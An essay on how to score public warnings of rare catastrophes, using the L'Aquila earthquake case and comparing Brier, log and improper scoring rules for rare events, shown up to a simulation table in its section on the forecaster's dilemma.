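# Scoring the track record of public warnings about low-probability technological catastrophes

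## What a warning claims, and when it is worth acting on

A warning of catastrophe is a public statement that a specific disaster could happen, made to get somebody to act. Engineers have warned of reactor accidents, economists of financial crises, epidemiologists of pandemics, and computer scientists of losing control over artificial intelligence. Scoring their track record means comparing what they said with what then happened. This is hard because the disasters are rare, which leaves few outcomes to check against, and because many warners give neither a probability nor a date. Most warnings are not followed by a disaster. The few that are get nearly all the attention, although some of those warners were merely lucky.

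Any score also depends on what the warner claimed and how a sensible listener should have responded. An earthquake is a good first case because seismologists can put rough numbers on the risk.

### L'Aquila, 2009

Early on 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila, in central Italy, killing 309 people and driving more than 65,000 from their homes. Small tremors had shaken the area since January. Gioacchino Giuliani, a local laboratory technician, had frightened people by predicting earthquakes from radon gas measurements, and at least two of his predictions were false alarms. On 31 March, Italy's Department of Civil Protection convened its expert panel, the Major Risks Commission, in the city. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), the panel concluded that a run of small tremors is not a sure precursor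 of a strong earthquake. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told the press that there was "no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy".

The seismologist Thomas Jordan chaired the international commission that Italy appointed after the L'Aquila earthquake. In *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), he calls the panel's statement correct but incomplete and De Bernardinis's incorrect.

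*Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 for an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, based on what could have been known in the days before. The figure comes from *Real-time forecasting following a damaging earthquake* (Marzocchi and Lombardi, 2009). Marzocchi and Lombardi began sending daily forecasts to Civil Protection only after the main shock, so residents had no such estimate beforehand.

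In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) reports that the scientists won their appeal, and that in November 2015 Italy's Supreme Court confirmed their acquittal but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for De Bernardinis. According to Jordan, the prosecutors accused the defendants of giving false reassurance, which people took as a categorical promise that no large earthquake would come. Seismologists call this an anti-alarm. Scientific societies around the world had protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, which is true but does not answer that charge. The earth science magazine Eos reported that the charges concerned 29 of the deaths. One resident, Vincenzo Vittorini, recalled authoritative claims that each shock made a big one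 less likely, and he persuaded his frightened family to stay indoors that night. The building collapsed and killed his wife and daughter.

Jordan estimates that the tremors near L'Aquila had raised the chance of a large earthquake perhaps 100-fold above its long-term average, but that an alarm was still more than 100 times as likely to be wrong as staying silent. A correct warning would have said both. With the chance at 1 in 1,000, the authorities would not have been justified in saying that a large earthquake was about to hit, even though one did. Saying there was no danger was also unjustified, and would have been even if no earthquake had come. Jordan argues that the authorities instead let themselves be drawn into the yes-or-no question of whether a larger earthquake would come, which they could not answer.

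### The parts of a scorable warning

The international commission strictly distinguished a prediction, which is a claim that an event will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability. A scenario describes how a disaster might unfold, which can help planners, but it includes no estimate of how likely that is, so no outcome can count against it. A warner asks people to act on a possibility, which takes more commitment than describing a scenario but much less certainty than making a prediction.

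To be open to scoring at all, a warning has to state five things:

- The event, in terms that would let two strangers agree afterwards whether it happened. For an earthquake this includes the place.
- The severity. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step of one magnitude, so shocks above 5.5 are some six times as common as shocks above 6.3. Two seismologists who agree completely about L'Aquila could give probabilities that far apart just by choosing different thresholds.
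- A deadline. Without one, the warning can never become a false alarm.
- A probability, or at least a range.
- Whether the probability assumes that nobody acts. If engineers hear that a dam will probably fail, repair it, and the dam holds, the warning has worked, and a careless scorer will record a false alarm.

The last item matters because people can reduce the harm from a disaster without changing its physical cause. In an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke divides risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, their capacity to cope, and the response. Nobody can stop an earthquake, but it harms people only if they are inside a weak building when it comes. If everyone in a town sleeps in a field on the night of an earthquake, a warning of the earthquake counts as a hit, but a warning of mass deaths counts as a false alarm.

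Many public warnings don't give a probability, an end date or a clear threshold for severity. The sentence "A devastating earthquake could strike L'Aquila in the near future" would be right if one struck next week, and still right if none struck for ten years, because "could" is true of any probability above zero and "the near future" has no end date. The warning can therefore be scored as a hit but never as a false alarm. People could also argue about whether a smaller earthquake counted as "devastating". The Major Risks Commission's statement that small tremors are not a *sure* precursor has the same defect in the other direction, since it is true whether the chance of a large earthquake is one in a million or nine in ten.

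A precise prediction can still add nothing to what past records show. The international commission gives the example of a prediction that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy within the next year. It specifies a place, a size and a deadline, and it will almost certainly come true. The commission calls such a prediction reliable but not skilful, since anyone with a catalogue of past earthquakes could have made it.

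### Counting warnings and outcomes

Once warnings have deadlines, a scorer can sort every case by whether anyone warned and whether the disaster followed. The figures below are invented. They cover 1,000 comparable cases, such as swarms of small tremors, and in each case a forecaster either issues a warning or stays silent.

| | Disaster follows | No disaster by the deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
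| Warning | 5 hits | 95 false alarms | 100 |
| No warning | 5 misses | 895 correct silences | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often the event happens in the whole set, here 10 times in 1,000, or 1%. Somebody with no special knowledge should start from that figure. The base rate depends on which cases the scorer counts as comparable, and for a disaster without close precedents that choice can determine the result.

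Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 warnings and disaster follows 5 of them. The forecaster was well calibrated if they put the chance of disaster at 5% in each warning, but badly overstated the risk if they put it at 50%.

Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the cases in which the event happens than to the others. This forecaster discriminated usefully, warning before half of the disasters and before fewer than a tenth of the uneventful cases. A forecaster can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Someone who answers "1%" in all 1,000 cases is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which town to worry about. Someone who says "2%" before each disaster and "1%" otherwise separates the cases perfectly, but 2% is far too low for cases that all end in disaster. Lerch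 and colleagues, following earlier work on weather forecasts, point out that discrimination alone is not enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

Most of the warnings in the table were false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the events are rare. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting observed that when an event's probability is always low, any rule for turning probabilities into alarms will often produce false alarms, missed events, or both. The forecaster could reduce the 95 false alarms by warning less often, but would then miss more of the ten disasters. How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't record.

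### The break-even probability

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss *L*, and a precaution costing *C* would prevent it entirely. Someone who does nothing suffers the loss with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* for certain. On average, acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which is to say when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the break-even probability. It is higher if the precaution removes only part of the loss, so a precaution that is half as effective has twice the break-even probability.

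Suppose a warning gives a 5% chance of a $1 trillion loss, which a $10 billion precaution would prevent. The stated risk is five times the break-even probability of 1%. The precaution has an expected saving of $50 billion (5% of $1 trillion), or $40 billion after subtracting its cost. Yet in 19 of 20 such cases, no loss will occur even if no one acts on the warning.

A government that acted on twenty such warnings, each about a disaster with a 5% chance of happening, would spend $200 billion and, on average, avert one loss of $1 trillion. If the risks are independent, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of the disasters would have happened even without the spending. Voters would then have paid $200 billion for no visible benefit, even though acting on each warning was the right decision.

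A false alarm is therefore not by itself an error. The warning was wrong if it stated too high a probability, but a single outcome without a disaster is little evidence of that. A long series of such outcomes can be strong evidence. If one person issued a hundred independent warnings, each stating a 5% risk, and nobody took precautions, the chance of seeing no disasters would be about 0.6% if the stated risks were correct. After such a series, listeners would have good reason to discount that person's next warning.

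Seismologists have done this calculation for L'Aquila. *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) compared the expected loss of life with the cost of moving people out of vulnerable buildings, and found the risk before the main shock too low to justify it. *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis with a new forecasting model, valuing a life at $1 million and considering evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. At $50, evacuation breaks even when a person who stays has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying per day.

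The answer depended on the model. In an ordinary period, the daily chance of a shock of magnitude 6.3 or more in the area is about 0.002%. Standard models, which raise the probability when tremors become more frequent, gave 0.005% to 0.01% just before the main shock. Gulia and colleagues also accounted for the growing share of larger tremors among the small ones, and their figure peaked at about 0.45%. On that estimate, evacuating the most fragile buildings would have been worth $50 per person per day from three days before the earthquake. Even then, they point out, the chance of no such earthquake on a given day was above 99%. They built the model knowing that the disaster had happened, and they want it tested on past sequences of tremors, including ones that faded away, before anyone considers using it. Until then, it is weak evidence of what the experts of 2009 should have advised.

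People could take a smaller precaution than evacuating, such as spending a night outdoors, which takes little effort and which Jordan describes as a customary response to tremors in that part of Italy. Many did so after two shocks around midnight, and *Introducing the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake* credits this with keeping the toll lower than the damage would suggest. Sleeping in the car may be worthwhile even when the probability of an earthquake is far too small to justify evacuating a city. A correct warning on 31 March could have stated that a damaging earthquake remained very unlikely but was much more likely than usual, and that anyone in an old masonry house who felt a strong shock would do well to sleep elsewhere.

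The formula also helps divide responsibility, since scientists can estimate *p*, but weighing *C* against *L* is a matter for the public and its officials. Jordan counts the confusion of these roles among the main lessons of the case. In a wiretapped call before the meeting, the head of Civil Protection said "we want to reassure the public", so the experts arrived to support a decision already made. By then, *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009), published nine days before the earthquake, had proposed basing decisions on scientists' estimates, combining eruption probabilities with cost-benefit analysis for Vesuvius and the neighbouring Campi Flegrei.

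### Why the size of the loss belongs in the score

The break-even rule needs the size of the loss as well as its probability, but the two-by-two table counts a disaster that kills thirty people and one that kills thirty thousand as one hit each. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) separate binaries, which are predictions with a yes-or-no result, from exposures in which the gain or loss varies with the size of the event. They argue that most real exposures vary in this way and that binaries capture them poorly.

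Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates the gap between accuracy and payoff with a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast if the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, because the average outcome is then a loss of 1.1%. Scored on direction alone, a forecaster who always predicted a rise would be right nine times in ten, but would eventually ruin anyone who kept investing on those forecasts.

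How much this matters depends on how losses are distributed. Among people taller than two metres, the average height is only slightly above two metres, so the threshold describes the group well. Taleb calls such quantities thin-tailed. War deaths and earthquake damage are fat-tailed. The probability that they exceed a large size *K* falls only as *K* to the power −α, so a smaller α makes extreme events more likely. The average size of events beyond a high threshold is then α/(α − 1) times the threshold. With α at 1.15, a value Taleb uses for illustration, the multiplier is about 7.7. In the example above, a disaster "of at least $1 trillion" would cost $7.7 trillion on average, and if the same $10 billion precaution still prevented it, the break-even probability would drop from 1% to 0.13%. Taleb concludes that when losses are fat-tailed, there is no typical disaster for a yes-or-no forecast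 to refer to.

Taleb dismisses calibration as an academic exercise. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, add that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the statistical methods designed for extreme events. This is too strong. The rule *p* > *C*/*L* still depends on *p*, and anyone who accepts many false alarms to avoid ruin is assuming that ruin is not vanishingly improbable. The loss is also harder to estimate than the probability. If α is 1.05 instead of 1.15, the multiplier rises from 7.7 to 21, and a short list of past disasters is rarely enough to distinguish the two values. Taleb grants that binary forecasts are less exposed to such errors. A workable compromise is to ask a warner for the probabilities of losses above, say, $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and to count a miss on the largest more heavily than a miss on the smallest.

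All of this requires the scorer to go back to what people knew before the event, which is difficult for anyone who knows the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Lerch and colleagues quote a complaint about this from 1607, an epigram in which the crowd calls a man wise when his bad plan succeeds and calls even Cato a fool when a prudent plan fails. Most swarms of small tremors die out. If the one at L'Aquila had done so, hardly anyone would remember the press conference of 31 March, but the claim that the tremors were making the city safer would have been just as false.

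## How scoring rules handle rare events

Once a warner has put a probability and a deadline in writing, a scorer no longer has to reconstruct what that person believed, which leaves less room for hindsight. The scorer still needs a formula that turns each stated probability and its outcome into a grade, and the obvious formula can reward forecasters for denying risks they believe in. Under that formula, forecasters score the probability they gave to whatever happened, so someone who said 30% scores 0.3 points if the event occurs and 0.7 if it doesn't. An inspector who believes that a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year would expect to score 0.9802 points on average by saying 1%, and 0.99 by saying 0%.

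A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to score best by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect any other answer to score worse. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the points rule is improper and presents the log score as a remedy. The log score and the older Brier score are both strictly proper.

### Two proper scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who said 20% gets a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 otherwise. Now let *q* be the probability that the forecaster really believes. The penalty they expect from stating *p* is

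*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² reaches its minimum of zero when *p* equals *q*, so they get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief, *q*.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is ln *p* if the event occurs and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. The same 20% forecast scores −1.61 or −0.22. The expected score is

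*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

and its slope with respect to *p* is (*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The slope is positive while *p* is below *q* and negative once *p* is above it, so the expected score peaks at *p* = *q*.

By the same algebra, if *q* is the true probability of the event, even a perfect forecaster should expect a Brier penalty of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0099 for a 1% risk. For this reason, Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns medical researchers against comparing scores across groups of patients. In simulations with 1,000 patients, forecasts that were all ten percentage points too high had a median Brier score of 0.064 on one set of risks, while perfect forecasts scored 0.168 on another. A pundit with an average Brier score of 0.01 may simply have answered "0%" to a list of questions about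 1% risks, so Brier scores are only worth comparing between people who answered the same questions.

### When flat denial beats an overestimate

The Brier score can rank forecasters of rare events strangely, even when they answer the same questions. The table shows the average penalty for various forecasts when the true probability of a disaster is 1%. The sign of the log score is reversed so that lower is better in both columns.

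| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01000 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.0701 |
| 1% (true) | 0.00990 | 0.0560 |
| 2% | 0.01000 | 0.0591 |
| 3% | 0.01030 | 0.0652 |
| 10% | 0.01800 | 0.1273 |

When the true risk is 1%, an expert who honestly forecasts 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, where lower is better. Somebody who denies the risk and forecasts zero scores 0.0100, and somebody who overstates it threefold scores 0.0103. Denial therefore beats overstatement, and the honest expert is barely ahead of either. Serafini and colleagues prove more generally that, for any true probability below one half, a forecast of zero beats every forecast more than twice the true probability. This happens because the Brier score depends on the absolute size of the error. With a true risk of 1%, a forecast of zero is off by one percentage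 point and a forecast of 3% is off by two.

The Brier score can rank a forecast of zero above one that overstates a small probability, and Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this a reason to abandon it. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of 0 scores better on average than a forecast of one in four, although the first forecaster rules out an event that will repeatedly happen and the second correctly gives it a fairly low probability. With a true probability of 1 in 1,000, zero likewise scores better than 1 in 400. Jewson concedes that the argument appeals to intuition and isn't a mathematical proof. The Brier score is still proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability.

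The Brier score can be derived from how much listeners lose by relying on a forecast. Suppose each listener can pay *θ* to avert a loss of 1, which makes *θ* their break-even probability, and acts only when the stated probability *p* exceeds *θ*. If the disaster happens, each listener with *θ* above *p* did nothing and is 1 − *θ* worse off than if they had acted. If it doesn't happen, each listener with *θ* below *p* wasted *θ*. When break-even probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, these regrets add up to (1 − *p*)²/2 if the disaster happens and *p*²/2 if it doesn't, which is half the Brier score in each case.

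So the Brier score suits an audience in which only one listener in a hundred has a break-even probability below 1%. Denying a 1% risk to that audience misleads hardly anyone. But precautions against catastrophe can break even at far lower probabilities, such as 1 in 20,000 per day for a $50 evacuation near L'Aquila. The same sum gives the log score if the number of listeners at each *θ* is proportional to 1/(*θ*(1 − *θ*)). That distribution puts about as many listeners between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%.

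Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, make the corresponding argument for forecasts of earthquake counts. Squared error weights all decision thresholds equally, while a logarithmic-type score gives most weight to small ones. They conclude that the logarithmic type is more relevant to earthquakes because the thresholds for real precautions are very low.

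### What the log score costs

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that the Brier score penalises two forecasts equally on average if they miss the true probability by the same number of percentage points in opposite directions, whereas the log score penalises the more uncertain forecast less. If the true risk is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% are equally far off, but the lower one loses over five times as much expected log score.

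The logarithmic score also penalizes forecasters who overstate the risk. It treats a threefold overestimate and a threefold underestimate alike only in cases where the disaster happens. In the far more numerous cases where it doesn't, the higher forecast always scores slightly worse. With a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 3% does as badly on average as one of about 0.175%, which is nearly six times too low. A forecast of 10% does much worse than one of 0.1%. The expected penalty grows without limit only as a forecast approaches 0% or 100%.

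Because the log score's penalty is unlimited, one event to which a forecaster gave zero probability outweighs any number of good forecasts, and even without a zero, a few surprises can dominate the total. A common fix is to score any forecast that gave less than, say, 0.1% to what happened as if it had given 0.1%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, points out that the resulting score is no longer proper. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 0.05%. A forecaster who says 0.05% and one who says zero get the same score if it happens, but the one who said zero scores slightly better if it doesn't. Denying the risk therefore again gives the better expected score, and it does so for the very rare events that led the scorer to choose the log score. A better fix is to announce in advance the lowest and highest permitted forecasts, such as 0.01% and 99.99%.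 Forecasters then get their best expected score by stating their belief, or the nearest permitted figure if their belief is outside that range.

The log score with such limits is the better default for warnings of rare disasters. Serafini and colleagues say much the same about alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

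### How little one quiet year shows

A proper score ranks forecasters correctly on average, but a single case may provide almost no evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance within the year and another gives it 1%. If the year passes without a disaster, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that outcome under the first forecast divided by its probability under the second, is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Someone who thought the two forecasters equally credible should now favour the second very slightly. If the disaster happens, the ratio is 0.05/0.01, or 5, and the same person should favour the first by five to one.

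If one forecaster puts the annual risk of a disaster at 5% and another puts it at 1%, about 17 quiet years halve the odds in favour of the 5% forecaster, and a single disaster offsets 39 quiet years. Evidence accumulates more slowly for smaller risks. A century without a disaster favours a forecast of 1 in 10,000 per year over one of 1 in 1,000 by a ratio of only 1.09.

The log score adds up the evidence for one forecaster over another. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that when events are independent, a forecaster's total log score is the logarithm of the joint probability they gave to the actual outcomes. The difference between two forecasters' totals is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them.

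If a warner issues forty independent warnings, each of a 5% risk, and all forty probabilities are correct, the chance that none comes true is 0.95^40, or about 0.13. If the true risk is 1% each time, the chance is 0.67. A record of forty warnings that didn't come true therefore favours 1% over 5% by about 5 to 1, which is reason to rate the warner lower, but not to dismiss them.

How many cases would settle the matter? If the true probability is *q* and one forecaster has stated it correctly, each case adds, on average,

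*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in their favour over a rival who said *p*. Dividing the logarithm of 20 by this amount gives the number of independent cases needed, on average, for evidence of 20 to 1.

| Forecasts compared | True probability | Cases needed for 20-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 5% | 73 |
| 5% and 1% | 1% | 121 |
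| 1% and 0.1% | 1% | 213 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.1% | 445 |

The larger number in each pair is for the forecaster whose low estimate was correct. Each disaster is strong evidence that an estimate was too low, but it takes a long run of cases without a disaster to show that one was too high.

These are averages, and luck makes a large difference. After 121 cases with a true risk of 1%, the likelihood ratio in favour of the calm forecaster is 147 to 1 with no disasters, 28 to 1 with one, and only 5 to 1 with two. The chance of two or more disasters is about one in three, and the evidence would then fall short of 20 to 1 even though the calm forecaster had the probability exactly right. Few people have issued 121 comparable warnings with stated probabilities, let alone 445.

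### Correlated warnings

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Forty warnings that forty different banks will fail this year are not independent, because the banks all depend on the same economy. In the extreme case, the banks either all fail or all survive, and the forty warnings count as one. If each bank's risk really was 5%, the chance that none fails is then 95% instead of 13%, so a scorer learns almost nothing from a year without failures.

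A standard approximation covers milder dependence. If the outcomes of any two cases have a correlation of *r*, then *n* cases contain about as much information about the average risk as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, forty warnings contain about as much information as eight independent ones, and adding more warnings could never raise that number above ten.

Dependence between events can also make an unskilled forecaster look skilled. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, invented a rule that requires no knowledge of geology. After any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, it predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. They applied it to the 2,013 such earthquakes in a global catalogue for 2000–2004. To avoid giving the rule credit for aftershocks, they ignored any earthquake that followed a larger one nearby.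 The rule still predicted 85 earthquakes.

Luen and Stark then kept the predictions fixed and shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times, a common way to estimate how many predictions would succeed by chance. No shuffle produced more than 48 successes, and the test put the probability that chance would do as well as the rule below 0.001. The rule did well only because earthquakes tend to cluster, and shuffling the dates destroys that clustering. They recommend comparing a forecaster with a simple rule of this kind instead of with chance, just as a meteorologist should at least beat the rule that tomorrow's weather will be like today's.

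### Ten thousand cells and no verdict

Earthquake forecasters have more cases to work with than almost anyone else who studies disasters, because they can divide a country into thousands of cells and forecast each one. Serafini and colleagues used simulations to test how often that many cases are enough to tell a good forecast from a bad one. In their simplest design, every cell has the same true probability of an earthquake, and two forecasters compete over 10,000 cells. One gives each cell a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the other gives a third of that.

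The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the expected difference between the two forecasters' scores, and named a winner only if the whole interval lay on one side of zero. Otherwise they reported "no preference". With the Brier score, the forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 wins if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the rival wins if fewer than two do.

Ten thousand cells are usually too few to reveal a threefold error in an earthquake forecast. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 per cell, about ten cells should have an earthquake. The Brier score is then inconclusive 79% of the time, favors the right forecaster 21% of the time and favors the wrong one about once in 2,000 tries. The log score does somewhat better, favoring the right forecaster 30% of the time and being inconclusive 70% of the time. If the lower forecast is correct, both scores are inconclusive about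 85% of the time.

This differs from the few hundred cases in the table above because the two calculations use different standards. A likelihood ratio assumes that one of the two forecasters is right. If the higher forecast is true, 10,000 cells would typically give evidence of about 75 to 1 in its favor. The confidence interval allows the true probability to be anything, including a value halfway between the two forecasts. This stricter standard is usually fairer because a real contest rarely includes a forecaster who is exactly right.

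Real data lead to a similar result. Brehmer and colleagues compared five models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each of 8,993 Italian grid cells over the following week, on 5,514 days between 2005 and 2020. Each model made nearly 50 million forecasts, but there were only about 260 earthquakes. Because the forecast weeks overlap, each earthquake counts seven times, and treating the days as independent would overstate the evidence. Brehmer and colleagues used the Diebold–Mariano test, which allows for correlation between the scores of nearby days.

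The test clearly separated the best model from the two weakest, but not from the runner-up. If the best model and the runner-up were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Under squared error, the runner-up scored better than the best model.

A forecast may pass a statistical test only because there is too little data to reveal its faults. In *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010), a test of the predicted mix of magnitudes could not reject any of the forecasts over periods of 5 to 57 years, largely because the mixes they predicted were so similar. Dimer de Oliveira (2012), in *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, raises the same problem for tests of whether the world's largest earthquakes cluster in time. These earthquakes are so few, and the catalogues so short, that the usual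 tests could easily miss real clustering.

### A score that paid people to disagree

Seismologists had also ranked models with the parimutuel gambling score, which Serafini and colleagues prove to be improper. It works like a betting pool. For each cell, a forecaster who gave probability *p* earns *p*/*m* − 1 if an earthquake happens and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) − 1 if none does, where *m* is the average forecast of everyone in the pool. The rewards always add up to zero. If the true probability is *q*, the expected reward is

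(*p* − *m*)(*q* − *m*)/(*m*(1 − *m*)).

A forecaster therefore has a positive expected gain when their forecast is on the same side of the average forecast as the true probability, and the gain grows as the forecast moves further from the average, even well past the truth. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, and three forecasters say 0%, 0.1% and 0.3%. Their average of 0.133% is too high, so the two lower forecasters both have a positive expected gain, but the one who says 0% has four times the expected gain of the one who correctly says 0.1%.

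The score rewards forecasters for denying the risk when the rest of the pool overstates it, and for exaggerating the risk when the rest are complacent. As the pool grows, a wider range of wrong forecasts scores better than the correct one. The score is proper when only two forecasters bet against each other, but even then analysts can misuse it by scoring each model separately against a common reference model and comparing the winnings. In the simulation with 10,000 cells, Serafini and colleagues used a reference forecast that was five times too high. The score then almost never ranked the correct forecast above one that was three times too low, and it ranked the low forecast higher a third of the time.

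Less formal judgements can have the same fault. Grading pundits by how far they stood from the consensus, on the side that turned out right, gives them a reason to overstate their disagreement. A Brier or log score depends only on a person's own forecast and the outcome, so nobody can gain by exaggerating their distance from the consensus.

### What a scorer can use instead

When a disaster is too rare to score, a scorer can look for something related that happens more often. One option is to pool many similar sites. If one forecaster gives a certain type of dam a 0.1% chance of failing in any year and another gives it 1%, watching a single dam for a lifetime will not show which is right. Following 45 dams for ten years gives 450 dam-years, about the number in the last row of the table. Dams on the same river can fail in the same flood, however, so the effective number is smaller. Pooling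 also tests only the average, so someone who says 0.1% for every dam may be right about the type as a whole and badly wrong about a cracked dam.

Smaller events of the same kind are another source of data. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step of one magnitude, so forecasts of shocks above magnitude 4 can be scored against about a hundred times as many events as forecasts of shocks above magnitude 6. This is why the Italian comparison used magnitude 4. But extrapolating from small events to large ones is risky. Luen and Stark note that the scaling rules used to do this generally come from data on other parts of the world, and doubt that they hold for a region as small as the San Francisco Bay Area. The ratio between small and large shocks may also change over time. The model that Gulia and colleagues applied to L'Aquila relied on such a change before the main shock.

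A forecaster can also state a distribution of severity, such as a 5% chance of a loss above $100 billion, 1% above $1 trillion and 0.2% above $10 trillion. A loss of $300 billion then provides a result for all three statements. The continuous ranked probability score extends this to every threshold by adding up the Brier penalties. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a version that gives more weight to high thresholds. It remains proper because the scorer fixes the weights beforehand and counts every case. Like the Brier score, it is lenient towards forecasters who deny the risk at thresholds that losses rarely exceed, so the log score is again the safer choice for a few very high thresholds.

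Scoring must count every case, because grading forecasters only on the disasters that occurred encourages them to exaggerate. Forecasters can also game a score that selects cases by what was forecast. Taggart imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only in the hours for which system A forecasts at least 20 mm. The developers of system A can then avoid comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

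No proper score can fully verify what a forecaster says about the most extreme losses. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* by mixing distributions. Blending a fat-tailed distribution into a correct, thin-tailed forecast with a weight of one in a million hardly changes the expected score, and a smaller weight changes it even less. Yet beyond some size of loss, the blended forecast is as fat-tailed as the distribution added to it. However many cases scorers have collected, they could not distinguish the correct forecast from some forecast with a far heavier tail. They can still score the probability of a loss above a stated amount, such as $1 trillion, and a few such probabilities are often enough to decide on a precaution. But a good score is no evidence for a forecaster's value of α, the number that determines how bad the worst cases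 get.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) offers a check that goes somewhat beyond scores. It tests whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts implied, and whether the amounts by which they exceed it follow the forecast distribution. A forecaster can pass either test and fail the other, and someone whose forecasts are well calibrated overall may still fail in the tail. The paper applies the method to European rainfall forecasts, for which data are plentiful. With disasters, the threshold has to be low enough for some outcomes to exceed it, and there may still be few of them. For example, a forecaster might say that half of all floods costing over $1 billion will cost over $2 billion, when the record contains only four floods above the lower figure. If the forecaster is right, there is still a one in sixteen chance that all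 four cost more than $2 billion, so even that result would not show that the forecast was wrong.

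## Why judging forecasters only after a disaster rewards alarmists

Proper scores work only if the scorer counts every case, which rarely happens in public debate. Newspapers, inquiries and courts tend to examine forecasts after a disaster, and then only the forecasts about that disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press credited economists who had predicted it with superior foresight, under headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". Lerch and colleagues, who describe this coverage, call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people grade forecasts only when a catastrophe has happened, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy, and even the most skilful forecaster will look bad.

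On the podcast Freakonomics, the economist Steven Levitt said that his mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in fifteen years, and talked a lot about those two predictions. Anyone who checked her forecasts only after crashes would find a perfect record. If each prediction counts as a probability of 100%, her Brier score over all fifteen years is 0.87, where lower is better. Someone who said 50% every year would have scored 0.25. Levitt points out that forecasters have every reason to remind people when they were right, but hardly anyone gains by compiling their failures.

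### Adding 2.5 to every forecast

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation. Each case has an outcome, which could represent the size of a loss, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know in advance, which accounts for a third of the variance, and noise that nobody can foresee.

Three forecasters each give their best guess in 10,000 cases. The perfect forecaster predicts the foreseeable part of each outcome. Another knows only the long-run average, which is 0, and always predicts that. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecaster's guess.

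| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

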